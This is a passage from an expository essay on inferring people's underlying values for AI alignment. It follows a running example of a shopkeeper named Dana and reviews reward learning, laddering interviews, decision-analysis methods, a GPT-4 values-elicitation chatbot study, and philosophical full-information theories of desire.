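Dana's beliefs can still make her choice less informative. If she suspects that the rivals' offer is a trick, she might support it with probability 0.5 even though she cares only about the shop. Her support would then raise the probability of the first account to about 0.71, and her opposition would lower it only to about 0.38. A useful test therefore has to distinguish between the possible goals in circumstances that Dana understands and believes are real.

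Research on reward learning has reached a similar conclusion. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a general framework for explaining why combining behaviour from several tasks can rule out more reward functions, as earlier researchers had noticed. Some changes to a reward function leave behaviour the same in one environment only because of how states follow one another there, so the same changes may alter behaviour in another environment.

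More environments don't automatically help, though. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grid worlds with the same kinds of cell, white and grey, but different layouts. An AI taught only in the first learns a reward function that works in both, while an AI taught only in the second is left with more possible reward functions, some of which fail in the first. Even unlimited feedback from the second wouldn't necessarily solve this, because what the AI can learn depends on how the available routes differ. If every route in a grid crosses the same number of grey cells, for instance, no choice of route can show whether someone minds grey. Similarly, watching Dana in ten more disputes wouldn't show whether she ultimately values her shop or the rivals' defeat if both are at stake together each time.

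### When the person may be irrational

So far, we have assumed that the person chooses sensibly given her beliefs, apart from some random variation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both the reward function and the planner from it.

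Any reward function is then compatible with any behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour whatever the reward function is. Dana may be campaigning because she wants to stop the plan and is good at getting what she wants. But she could also want the plan to succeed and always choose the worst way to achieve that, or want nothing and campaign regardless. Or she might want only to do exactly what she does. Seeing her in new circumstances wouldn't settle this, because each explanation can cover everything she would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows all of that.

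Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many theories fit the same data, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Once a program describes Dana's behaviour, it takes only a few more lines to specify that she wants nothing and always does this, or that she wants to do exactly this. These empty explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes very little extra code, so we can't even use simplicity to determine whether Dana wants the plan to fail or to succeed.

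The argument is less secure on whether a reasonable explanation of a person would be more complex than the empty ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it would. They point out that a full account of human bias would need a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer goals from behaviour. But all this could be true even if the reasonable explanation were the shortest way to generate the behaviour, since human behaviour is very complicated.

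A similar argument would cause trouble for physics. We could explain the history of the universe by laws that do nothing and a starting point that contains a list of everything that ever happens. Few physicists would give up on simplicity because of that. But the comparison is limited, because any split between planner and reward function works equally well for predicting what Dana will do, while an AI meant to help her must identify which part is the goal. The problem of the reversed reward function remains even if the conjecture is false.

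A modest assumption solves that problem. Marklund and Van Roy, for example, assume that people choose what they prefer more often than not, which rules out a Dana who reliably works against her own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind *normative*, because such assumptions define what counts as approximately rational and can't come from observation alone. Both think people must share many of these assumptions, since we constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes and often agree.

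To explain why Dana kept campaigning after the new figures, we need a less obvious assumption. She may be campaigning out of habit, which would be a mistake in her planner, or she may want the rivals beaten for its own sake, which would be part of her reward function. If she gave up the campaign once somebody pointed out that her shop was safe either way, most of us would conclude that it had been a habit, but only because we assume that what she does after thinking about it is a better guide to her goals than what she did before.

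## Can an interview find the value behind a stated aim?

Watching Dana campaign doesn't show whether she wants her shop safe or her rivals beaten, so we might ask her. An interviewer can raise situations she has never faced and ask about her reasons. But Dana may not know her reasons, or may not like them, and if the interviewer keeps pressing, she may make up a reason. Marketing researchers, decision analysts and philosophers all have techniques for finding out why people want what they say they want, and some AI researchers have used a chatbot to do this.

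### Asking why, again and again

*Laddering* is an interview technique from marketing. *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (Reynolds and Gutman, 1988) describes it in detail. The interviewer starts from something a person prefers about a product and keeps asking some version of "Why is that important to you?" The answers should move from a feature of the product, through its consequences for the buyer, to a personal value. One woman in a study of salty snacks preferred flavoured chips for their strong taste, which made her eat less. Eating less kept her from getting fat, and a better figure mattered to her self-esteem.

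Before the new figures came out, Dana's ladder might have gone from the signatures to the council's motion, then to the plan's defeat, and finally to her shop and the pleasure of working for herself. If the interviewer comes back after she has seen the figures, the ladder may stop at the defeat. Asked why it matters that they lose, she may say that they deserve to, and asked why that matters, she may say "it just does." We would expect that answer for a terminal goal, but people also give it when they are bored with the question, embarrassed by the answer or have never thought about it.

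Reynolds and Gutman have often seen interviews stall like this, mainly because the respondent doesn't know the answer or because the subject has become too sensitive and she changes it, goes quiet or argues about something else. To get her talking again, they recommend asking about a particular occasion, about how her habits have changed over the years, or about what her friends might want in the same situation. The interviewer can also drop the subject and return to it later. Another option is for him to confess something personal, "typically fabricated", to make her feel less inhibited, though they call this the most dangerous option.

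In one of Reynolds and Gutman's sample interviews, a respondent likes the carbonation in a wine cooler, a bottled drink made with wine. Asked about the benefit, the respondent doesn't think there is one and has "no particular reason" for liking it. The interviewer waits silently. It then occurs to the respondent that carbonation makes the drink crisp and refreshing, which is especially good after mowing the lawn, and that the drink feels like a reward for finishing a disliked chore. Reynolds and Gutman put "accomplishment" at the top of this ladder.

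The respondent may always have liked the bubbles for this reason and needed a moment to find the words. Reynolds and Gutman see it roughly this way, describing respondents as discovering "nonconscious" reasons. But the silence also made it clear that "no particular reason" wouldn't do, and a helpful person could have put together a plausible story on the spot. We can't tell from the transcript which happened.

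This matters for Dana because she may be campaigning out of habit. Another respondent buys small bottles "out of habit", and the interviewer asks why not large ones. The respondent answers that large ones get warm and some of the drink goes to waste, and mentions being in charge of the family budget, so the ladder ends in responsibility to the family. An interviewer who asked Dana what would happen if she stopped collecting signatures could just as easily get from habit to loyalty. She might say she would be letting people down, which may be true without being the reason she goes out every evening. When no technique produces a ladder, Reynolds and Gutman suggest that the respondent may be inarticulate or unwilling to answer, but they don't mention the possibility that there was no further reason to find.

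Asking about friends carries a different risk, which is that the answer may not apply to the respondent. One respondent drinks wine coolers at parties "just because they have them", then guesses that the hosts serve an expensive drink to impress people, probably because of their self-esteem. The resulting ladder has self-esteem at the top, although the respondent was guessing about the hosts. Dana might likewise say that the other campaigners hate the group, and we would have to decide whether she was also talking about herself.

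A full interview usually takes 60 to 75 minutes. About three-quarters of respondents produce two or three ladders, and the rest produce no more than one. Researchers then count how often one answer leads to another across all the interviews and join the most common links into a map. A chain on the map may run from a product feature to a value even though no respondent gave the whole chain. A map of Dana's campaign, for example, might connect signatures to pride even if no campaigner's own answers did.

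Two decades later, Phillips and Reynolds (2009), in *A hard look at hard laddering*, still called for more work to validate both the free-flowing interview and its more structured variant. Computers can ask the questions too, but one laddering program stops after two levels. According to its background page, *Advanced*, repeated questions about goals soon reach core beliefs that a person may not want to discuss, and software can't notice her discomfort as a human interviewer can. If Dana wants the group beaten for its own sake, the questions would probably start to make her uncomfortable at this point.

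### Separating means from fundamental objectives

Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, used similar questions for a different purpose. In his 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking*, he argued that people should work out what they care about before they look at their options. He explains in *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, that values define everything a person cares about in a specific decision, and that options matter only as means to those values. He divides objectives into *fundamental objectives*, which are ends for the decision in question, and *means objectives*, which help achieve other objectives.

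Clemen and Reilly's textbook gives four questions for sorting them, which *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) lists. On Dana they would work like this:

- *Why is that important?* leads from a means towards an end, for example from the motion to the shop.
- *How can this objective be achieved?* leads back again, from the shop to the motion, or to a longer lease that she hadn't considered.
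- *What do you mean by that?* divides a broad objective into parts. By "a good street" she may mean a quiet one where shopkeepers know their customers.
- *Of what more general objective is this an aspect?* leads from the quiet back to the good street.

Laddering relies mainly on the first of these questions, and this can make a part of something look like a cause of it. If Dana says she wants quiet because she wants a good street, quiet may be part of what she means by a good street.

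Once the analyst has sorted the objectives, he compares the options using only the fundamental ones. JPT's *Asset Management* illustrates this with a pipeline whose operators want fewer accidents because accidents kill people, damage the environment and interrupt the flow of oil. If they gave an option credit for preventing accidents and again for saving lives, they would count the same good twice, as Dana would if she added the value of the motion to the value of the defeat. When she compares the campaign with a longer lease, she should judge each by how likely it is to save the shop and give no credit for the number of signatures.

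An objective that Keeney would call an end in one decision can be a means in another, according to an online summary of his book, also called *Value-Focused Thinking*. The survival of Dana's shop can count as fundamental while she is deciding how to respond to the plan, but it may be only a means if she is deciding whether to stay in business at all. An analyst can stop as soon as the list is good enough for the decision, but an AI that extrapolates Dana's wishes would have to keep going.

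The method can also encourage Dana to tidy up her reasons. When she draws a diagram of her objectives for a consultant, she will probably want something respectable at the top. She could write "protect the character of the street" and draw an arrow from "defeat the plan" to it. The arrow would record her belief that defeating the plan would protect the street, but it wouldn't show that this belief had ever moved her to act.

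### Taking the consequence away

A more direct approach is to ask Dana whether she would still want X if it didn't lead to Y, as Gloor did with the rare rodent. The interviewer could remove one consequence after another, asking whether she would still want the group to lose if her shop were safe, if the café were safe too, if nobody ever found out that her side had won, and if she had already lost touch with the other campaigners.

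If her wish disappears at one of these steps, the interviewer has probably found a reason she wanted the defeat. If it survives them all, she may want the defeat for its own sake, or for some other consequence that the dilemmas couldn't remove because nobody had named it.

The wording of the question matters as well. Suppose Dana values the plan's defeat at 0.4 for the sake of her shop and another 0.1 for its own sake, and values the evenings she would lose to a successful campaign at 0.2. She campaigns, because 0.5 is more than 0.2. If her shop were safe either way, winning would be worth only 0.1 to her, so she could truthfully say that she would stop. An interviewer who asked only whether she would still campaign would wrongly conclude that she had never wanted the defeat for its own sake. He should also ask whether she would still be pleased if the plan failed without any effort from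 her.

Some dilemmas remove so many of a thing's benefits that it is hard to know what is left. Gloor doubts that knowledge is valuable if it neither makes anyone happier nor satisfies any interest. Someone who agrees may have realised that she valued knowledge only as a means. Or she may be unable to imagine knowledge that doesn't satisfy even curiosity, and so be judging something else.

A dilemma can also make people defend themselves. If Dana has told the whole street that the group must lose, and the interviewer asks her to suppose that her shop is safe, she may reply that the group would only try again somewhere else. That could be a real reason she hadn't mentioned, or one she has just found because the old one no longer works. The interviewer can ask again, supposing this time that the group has disbanded, but she may then find another reason.

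### The objectives people forget

All three techniques work better if people can say what matters to them in a decision. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) tested how well people can do this. Participants first wrote down every relevant objective they could think of for an important personal decision. They then ticked all the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of about 30. Finally, they matched the ticked objectives to the ones they had written down. Those left unmatched were objectives they recognised but hadn't thought of.

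| Decision | Usable participants | Relevant objectives they had thought of | Relevant objectives they only recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an MBA course (already made) | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing an executive MBA course (already made) | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship (still to make) | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

People missed about half of their objectives each time, even in the internship study, where they had a week to think and could consult others. They often missed important ones. In the first study, 10 per cent of participants missed the objective they ranked highest, and 71 per cent missed at least one of their top five. The second study asked for the rankings about a week later, so that participants would be less likely to remember which objectives were their own. The figures there were higher, at 35 and 79 per cent.

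The master list may have suggested objectives that people didn't already hold. Bond and colleagues reply that the answers were anonymous and that participants were unlikely to have rated an objective as important if they had ticked it only to look thorough. In the internship study, they also had participants rate mentoring other employees, an objective that nobody had mentioned. It scored 2.9 out of 9, compared with 6.8 for the objectives people had recognised and 7.4 for those they had thought of themselves. So people don't give high ratings to every objective they are shown. But someone who sincerely adopted an objective on first seeing it would rate it just as highly as if she had held it for years.

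Keeney found much the same at Seagate, a disk-drive maker that was setting up a software company. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders and their own careers, and sent them written lists to correct. The combined list contained 39 objectives. On average, each executive had mentioned 14 of them, and only one had mentioned more than half. The executives agreed that the full list represented what the company wanted. This is weaker evidence of forgetting than the experiments, because an executive can accept an objective for the company that was never one of his own.

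Bond and colleagues didn't separate means from ends in their experiments, because the same objective can be a means for one person and an end for another. Their results don't show how many *terminal* goals people overlook, but they suggest that an interviewer who removes every consequence Dana has mentioned will probably leave others in place. If she has three reasons for wanting the plan to fail, and an independent one-half chance of mentioning each, she will mention all three only one time in eight.

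In a follow-up reported in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), Bond, Carlson and Keeney asked 94 students why they had missed objectives when choosing a poster. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, 49 per cent said they had thought too narrowly and 36 per cent said they hadn't thought hard enough. But the researchers had told the students in the question that people often miss a surprising number of objectives, and then asked them to explain why. The students' explanations may therefore be as unreliable as any other reasons an interviewer prompts.

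In a follow-up study, the researchers tried several remedies. People produced more objectives, of no lower quality, when they were given category names, or when someone challenged them to do better and warned them that important objectives were missing. Showing them sample objectives helped less. An interviewer could give Dana headings such as money, neighbours, reputation and feelings about the group. The last heading might bring out a grudge that she would never have volunteered. It might also suggest a grudge she didn't already hold, because, as the researchers recognise, people can construct objectives from general knowledge as well as recall them.

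### A chatbot that asks about attention

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, designed an interview to find the values behind people's slogans. The interview is the first step of *Moral Graph Elicitation*, a procedure meant to produce a collection of values that developers could use to train an AI. In it, a chatbot powered by OpenAI's GPT-4 asks people what an AI should consider when it answers a difficult question.

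Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are "not merely instrumental". Suppose you are choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with a dear friend. You look for one that is open and that allows the intimacy you value in a friendship. Both are criteria, but only the second is a value, because it involves something you want to uphold, honour or cherish.

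To find such criteria, the chatbot asks people what they pay attention to when they choose. Klingefjord and colleagues call the answers *attentional policies* and keep only the *constitutive* ones. A policy is constitutive if the person considers attending to that thing part of living well. A value is then a set of constitutive policies that someone often uses together, which makes it much more specific than a single word. Of three people who say they value honesty, one may attend to the strength of the evidence for what she says, another to how others might misunderstand her, and a third to whether her words feel true to herself.

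People seldom talk about their values in this way without help. If Dana opened with "Stop the plan", the chatbot could follow any of four lines of questioning:

| Line of questioning | When the chatbot uses it | What it might ask Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Similar choices | Usually at the start | What do you pay attention to when you decide how to help your street? |
| Underlying good | After a slogan or a rule | What good thing would stopping the plan make possible? |
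| Personal history | If she can't answer | When have you stood up for the street before, and what did you notice then? |
| Role models | If she has no story to tell | Whom do you admire for this, and what would they pay attention to? |

The chatbot is then instructed to check that the policies are constitutive for the person, not just instrumental. Dana might say that she looks for busy corners where she can collect signatures quickly, and for moments when a neighbour who was about to give up decides to stay. The first should fail the check, while the second could pass. GPT-4 turns whatever remains into a *values card* with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. Dana can ask it to change the card until she is satisfied.

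### Voting on which value is wiser

The cards alone don't show which value should take priority. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore ask participants which of two values is wiser in a given context. A value is wiser, in their sense, if someone who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other, because it clarifies what was really important about the other or balances the other against something else.

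The researchers instruct GPT-4 to write short stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person became wiser. If a majority agrees, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second. The values and arrows form the *moral graph*. The researchers then rank the values with PageRank, a web search method that gives a vote more weight if it comes from something that has received many votes.

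In one story, a person who wanted an AI to instil discipline in children comes to think that it should ignite their curiosity instead. She realises that she wanted discipline for the sense of achievement and personal growth it brings, and that curiosity can bring these more effectively. This makes discipline a means, even though it had passed an interview that should have filtered out merely instrumental criteria. Participants may well have been right that the change was wise. If they were, the card had recorded a sub-goal, or at best something she originally wanted partly for its own sake.

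Klingefjord and colleagues tried the procedure on 500 people, representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Each person chose one of three deliberately divisive questions. In the first, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to get a ten-year-old who won't do his homework to behave. The third asks for a description of the weapons the 6 January rioters used. The process took a median of 15 minutes, much less time than a laddering interview takes.

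Of these participants, 97 per cent ended up with a values card and 89.1 per cent felt well represented by the process. Three-quarters said they had gained respect for the others. The final graph contained 85 values and 100 arrows. On every relevant question about legitimacy, the procedure scored higher than two comparison studies of 300 people each, in which participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave.

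The researchers also looked for signs that the values of people with relevant expertise rise in the rankings. They found 60 conversations in which someone mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value among these people, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more participants voted, although it fell slightly in a simple vote count. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question.

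Another result is harder to interpret because the paper describes it in two ways. The main text says that 89 per cent of participants thought their value had ended up in a fair position in the graph, but an appendix gives the same figure for people who endorsed a "wiser" value ahead of their own. A participant could think their value's position was fair and still prefer it to the "wiser" one.

### Does the card state the motive?

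Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model rate how ideological each participant's first message was, for instance whether it repeated political slogans. They compared these ratings with whether participants later said that the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about, and found no correlation. People who began with slogans felt as well represented as everyone else, which suggests they didn't feel that the chatbot had tried to convert them.

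It doesn't follow that the chatbot had found the values behind the slogans. Dana cares about many things, and would probably endorse a card about helping neighbours to stay on the street even if she were campaigning only to see the group lose. Suppose that the card is as likely as not to state her motive. If it does, she endorses it with probability 0.95, and if it merely states something else she cares about, with probability 0.85. Her endorsement then raises the probability that the card states her motive from 0.5 to

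0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 0.53

These probabilities are invented, but some of the study's results suggest that participants were easy to please. To avoid duplicates, when a participant's new card matched an existing one, the software showed her the existing card instead. Many people were therefore judging a card from somebody else's interview, and 95 per cent still felt well represented after this merging. Participants also had to pick values that would be wise to apply to their chosen question. They picked cards from interviews about that question 38.2 per cent of the time and cards from interviews about the other questions 38.3 per cent of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise, but it could equally mean that most of the cards are hard to disagree with.

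The paper includes one interview in full, with the woman whose opening message was rated highest for ideology among those on abortion. She wrote that life is sacred to God, that the baby has a soul and that abortion would be murder. When the chatbot asked for a story from her own life, she said that she once thought she was pregnant in college, and would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. Her faith has matured since then, and she now thinks about how others would feel and turns to the Bible when she doesn't know what to do.

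The chatbot offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", which says ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She agreed, but only for Christians, because she believes that other religions are false and that encouraging people to follow them would violate her own. The chatbot explained that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide the AI's conversations with all users, but she still said no. It then asked only about her own conversations with ChatGPT. She replied, "Yes but only with fellow Christians," and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

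Klingefjord and colleagues present this as a success, and the interview did draw out something more personal than a slogan. But the card doesn't mention the sacredness of life or the restriction to Christians that she had insisted on three times. The chatbot's reassurance also seems to conflict with the purpose of the exercise, which is to collect values for a model that everyone will use. And her opening message may not have been a slogan with a deeper value behind it. If she believes that abortion kills a person with a soul, that belief explains her opposition well enough, and someone who respects religious beliefs in general could easily disagree with her.

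Klingefjord and colleagues partly concede the point in an appendix. They write that people can adopt an ideology for the sake of a value, but also because of peer pressure or for a value quite different from the advertised one, such as the feeling of sharing a cause with others. Dana, for example, may repeat the campaign's slogan because she likes her Thursday evenings. The researchers say we can distinguish a person's ideological stance from the values that led to it, "if they exist".

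The procedure has a further problem if Dana wants the group beaten for its own sake. A criterion counts as a value in their sense only if it is non-instrumental and she considers attending to it part of living well. A wish to see the rivals humiliated could be terminal and still fail this test if she is ashamed of it, much as Fred's hatred dropped out of his volition because he wished to be rid of it. This may be a sensible rule for deciding what an AI should act on, but we learn little from a card without hostility about whether Dana's hostility is a means or an end, because the procedure could leave it out in either case.

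Klingefjord and colleagues claim only that their method is robust to well-meaning people with ideological views. They say that malicious participants, such as those who set out to deceive the chatbot, would require other measures. They also accept that their approach isn't well suited to conflicts that are fundamentally about who wins and who loses. A dispute over a street plan that either goes ahead or doesn't may well be one of these. Klingefjord and colleagues expect such conflicts to show up as circles of arrows in the graph, with each value wiser than the next. The study produced one small circle, and they ignored its arrows. When they could find no value that balanced two others, which happened about 4 per cent of the time, they left the conflict out of the graph.

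The stories raise another difficulty, because GPT-4 both writes the cards and argues for moving from one to another. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that its biases could affect the graph and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. A test could show half the participants a story about someone who moves from discipline to curiosity, and the other half an equally good story about the reverse move. If majorities in both groups thought the person had become wiser, the votes would reflect the storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from users' conversations, which would help only if those stories were also chosen fairly.

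### Forty words about AI

More recent evidence shows how much depends on who interprets the answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses written survey answers from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries about how an AI should behave. The answers averaged about 40 words, and nobody asked follow-up questions. The paper treats them as "top of mind" preferences that recent news may have influenced, not as considered views.

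Truthfulness was requested by 49 per cent of respondents, and no other value reached a quarter. But some of them meant that the AI should cite sources, some that it should give expert opinion, and some that it should state unpopular views. Someone who asks for sources may want to check claims herself, while someone who asks for expert opinion may prefer not to check them. A good interviewer would have asked respondents why truthfulness mattered to them, which wasn't possible in the survey.

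The researchers also measured how well readers agreed on which values an answer expressed. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Two human readers scored 0.49 on a tenth of the answers, and a human and a language model scored 0.55 on the same sample. The second figure may be slightly high, because the human had already seen the model's results. On this evidence, a language model agrees with a human reader about as well as a second person does. But both figures show only moderate agreement, even though the readers were choosing from the same list of values.

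GPT-4 alone interprets Dana's answers in her interview, and it also decides what to ask next. The researchers could have a second chatbot interview her without seeing the first card, then compare the two cards. If one card were about neighbours and the other about fair procedures, at least one would probably be missing her main motive. If both were about neighbours, the chatbots might have found that motive, or Dana might have given both of them the account she prefers.

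To tell these apart, we would have to use the card to predict something that we couldn't predict from her slogan. Suppose the group offers to guarantee every lease on the street if the plan goes ahead. Dana might accept with probability 0.8 if she wants her neighbours to be able to stay, and 0.2 if she wants the group to lose. If she accepts, the probability that the card states her motive rises from 0.5 to 0.8, whereas her endorsement raised it only to 0.53.

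## Would a better-informed version of a person keep that person's values?

An interview shows what Dana wants now, but she may be wrong about the street, her rivals or herself. Yudkowsky's proposal relies on what she would want if she knew more and had thought longer. Philosophers worked on this idea long before anyone applied it to AI. Murphy (1999) quotes a nineteenth-century passage in which Henry Sidgwick linked a person's good to what she would desire if she had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like. Such theories are now called *full-information theories*, and Loeb (1995) describes them as enormously popular.

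Most of them are theories of what is good for a person, which may differ from what she ultimately wants. Dana could want the rivals beaten for its own sake and be worse off for wanting it.

### Exposing a desire to the facts

In his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, Richard Brandt proposed testing desires through a process he called *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which a person pictures the relevant information vividly, repeatedly and at a suitable time. He called a desire *rational* if it would survive this process or arise from it, and *irrational* if it would not survive.

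According to Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the person may draw on the accepted science of her day, other facts supported by publicly accessible evidence, and logic. An item counts only if it would affect particular desires. If Dana dwelt on the fact that everyone on the street will be dead in a century, she might care less about the rivals, but she would probably also care less about her shop and her lunch, so that fact would probably not count.

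Brandt took the idea from real psychotherapy but wanted facts and logic to be the only outside influence. According to Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, he excluded the therapist's prestige, the language of praise and blame, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. A therapist who followed his rules could go through the new figures with Dana every morning, explain why the rivals proposed their plan, and have her imagine in detail the week after their defeat, but could not tell her that grudges are ugly or calm her down first.

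Brandt does separate means from ends, but with a different test. In an earlier paper, he defined an *intrinsic* desire as one that would persist if the person stopped thinking about the probable consequences of what she desires and anything else that isn't part of the concept of it. Dana would have to think only about the rivals losing, not about what might follow. If her wish then went away, she had wanted them to lose only as a means to something else.

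This test is quicker than removing consequences one at a time, as an interviewer might, and it doesn't require anyone to list them. But Dana can deliberately set aside only the thoughts she knows she is having. Habitual wants also pass the test easily, because a person who wants something out of habit isn't thinking about its consequences. So Brandt's first test would count a habitual wish for the rivals' defeat as intrinsic, and the therapy would have to remove it.

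The therapy might fail, because Brandt accepts that some desires are so firmly learned in childhood that no amount of information will extinguish them. His definition makes those desires rational, which Sennett thinks is a serious mistake. An alcoholic may have lost his family, his job and his friends, know exactly why, and still want to drink. By Brandt's definition, his desire is rational because knowing the facts can't extinguish it.

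A survival test also needs a rule for when to stop. Suppose each session with the new figures weakens Dana's wish by 20 per cent. After ten sessions, about 11 per cent of it (0.8¹⁰) would remain. If each session weakened it by only 1 per cent, about 90 per cent would remain after ten, and it would take about 230 sessions to reduce it to a tenth. A therapist who stopped at ten would call the wish irrational in the first case and rational in the second, though it was fading for the same reason in both.

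Sennett suggests three categories instead of two. A desire would be irrational if learning the facts alters it, rational if learning them creates or strengthens it, and *non-rational* if learning them has no effect. This seems fairer to the alcoholic's case, but it doesn't help much with Dana's. A wish that no fact affects might be a compulsion or one of the things she cares about most. Her affection for her sister, for example, may not depend on any information about her sister.

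When Brandt calls a desire rational, he means only that it isn't irrational to have it, not that it would be irrational to lack it. If Dana's wish survived the therapy and her neighbour's didn't, it wouldn't be irrational for Dana to keep the wish or for her neighbour to lose it. A desire is rational if it survives the therapy in the person who has it, so nobody has to show that rival desires should be rejected.

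### An adviser who imagines being in her place

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, starts from a similar thought but asks a different question. He imagines giving a person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of himself, his circumstances and the laws of nature. He calls the result A+. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's situation, rather than what A+ wants for himself.

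His example is Lonnie, who is travelling abroad and feels miserable. Lonnie craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar and he expects it to settle his stomach. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him worse. He would therefore want Lonnie to drink clear liquids, though he knows how little Lonnie would enjoy them. Tad, a traveller in the same condition, happens to want clear liquids, and he recovers while Lonnie stays listless.

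The extra step matters because A and A+ need different things. A+ already has all the information there is, so he has no use for more, but he might well want A to look for some. Under a simpler theory, on which Lonnie should get whatever Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, Lonnie would have no reason to learn anything.

Railton also insists that the adviser doesn't make anything good by recommending it. Clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, which a fully informed adviser would notice. Railton compares this with radioactive decay. A perfectly informed physicist might give a particular event a one-in-five probability because of the physics of uranium, but her expectation doesn't make the uranium decay at that rate.

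His account also distinguishes means from ends. Something is intrinsically good for a person if it is in her interest without reference to any of her other interests. Clear liquids are not intrinsically good for Lonnie, because he needs them only to recover.

Dana-Plus would know whether the shop and the café are safe, how the campaign affects Dana's evenings, and how Dana would feel a month after winning. If the defeat wouldn't benefit Dana, Dana-Plus would probably want her to stop wanting it. But wanting something can itself be useful. A casual runner may get fitter if she badly wants to beat her neighbour, so an adviser who cared only about her fitness might want her to want to win. Dana-Plus might likewise want Dana to keep hoping for the rivals' defeat because the campaign has given her friends. Dana would then be right, according to Dana-Plus, to want the defeat for its own sake, even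 though the benefit to her comes from wanting it rather than from the defeat itself.

The opposite could also happen. Dana-Plus might see that Dana wants the rivals beaten as an end, and still advise against it because the wish keeps her awake at night. In both cases the adviser is answering a question about what is good for Dana, so it would be a mistake to read the answer as a list of her terminal goals.

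Railton accepts that some people may have an interest in things that others find repulsive. If Dana flourishes when her enemies fail, for example, Dana-Plus may advise her to enjoy their failures. Railton says we can object to cruel desires as morally bad, but it would be wishful thinking to suppose that satisfying them could never be part of anyone's good.

The advice also might not change what Dana wants. Railton expects that a person would feel a reason not to pursue something if she learned that her informed self would want her not to want it, but he adds that the desire may remain. If Dana still wanted the defeat after hearing from Dana-Plus, that wouldn't show that the advice was mistaken.

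### Wanting to want something

Railton remarks that Lonnie, if he learned what milk would do to him, would no longer want his desire for milk to be effective. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* centres on this kind of attitude. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do or have something, and a *second-order desire* is a desire about one's desires. Frankfurt was most interested in cases where a person wants a particular desire to move her to act. He called this kind of second-order desire a *second-order volition*, using "volition" in a different sense from Yudkowsky.

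Frankfurt used three drug addicts to illustrate desires about one's own desires. An unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants not to take it, and he wants to act on the second desire. When he takes the drug anyway, he may feel that a force other than his own will made him do it. A willing addict is glad to have the craving. A third addict, whom Frankfurt called a *wanton*, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

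Frankfurt was explaining what makes someone a person and what it means to have a free will. Yudkowsky's clause about being more the people we wished we were uses much the same idea to filter desires. Such a filter would keep or remove Dana's wish depending on whether she is glad to have it. If she has no view either way, there is no basis for doing either.

As in Fred's case, approval of this kind doesn't separate means from ends. Second-order desires can themselves be means. Suppose Dana wishes she didn't hate the rivals, but only because her sister is tired of hearing about them. If her sister started hating them too, Dana would be content to go on hating them. Now suppose instead that Dana thinks hatred is beneath her and would want to be rid of it even if nobody knew about it. In both cases she would tell an AI that she doesn't want to want the rivals' defeat, but only in the second does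 she reject the hatred for its own sake.

People also disagree about whether a second-order desire should prevail, since a person could always ask whether she wants to have that desire too. Frankfurt replied that someone can identify decisively with a first-order desire, and that further questions about higher orders are then pointless. This may end the series of questions, but Dana could have identified decisively with her grudge at the angriest meeting of the campaign.

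The three approaches can give different answers about the same wish:

| Why Dana wants the rivals to lose | Brandt's therapy | Railton's adviser | Approval of one's own desires |
|---|---|---|---|
| To save the shop, which is safe anyway | The wish goes once she takes in the figures | She should drop it unless it helps her in some other way | The wish could stay if she is glad to have it |
| Out of habit | It stays if the facts can't weaken it | She should drop it unless the habit does her good | It depends on what she thinks of the habit |
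| For its own sake, and she is glad of it | It stays if it survives the facts | She should keep it only if it is good for her | It stays |
| For its own sake, and she is ashamed of it | It stays if it survives the facts | Her shame counts as one of the costs | It goes |

### Does the better-informed Dana speak for Dana?

Suppose Dana-Plus, the better-informed version of Dana, says Dana should make peace with the group. Dana might reasonably ask why she should listen, since Dana-Plus began as Dana but now has a mind that Dana would hardly recognise.

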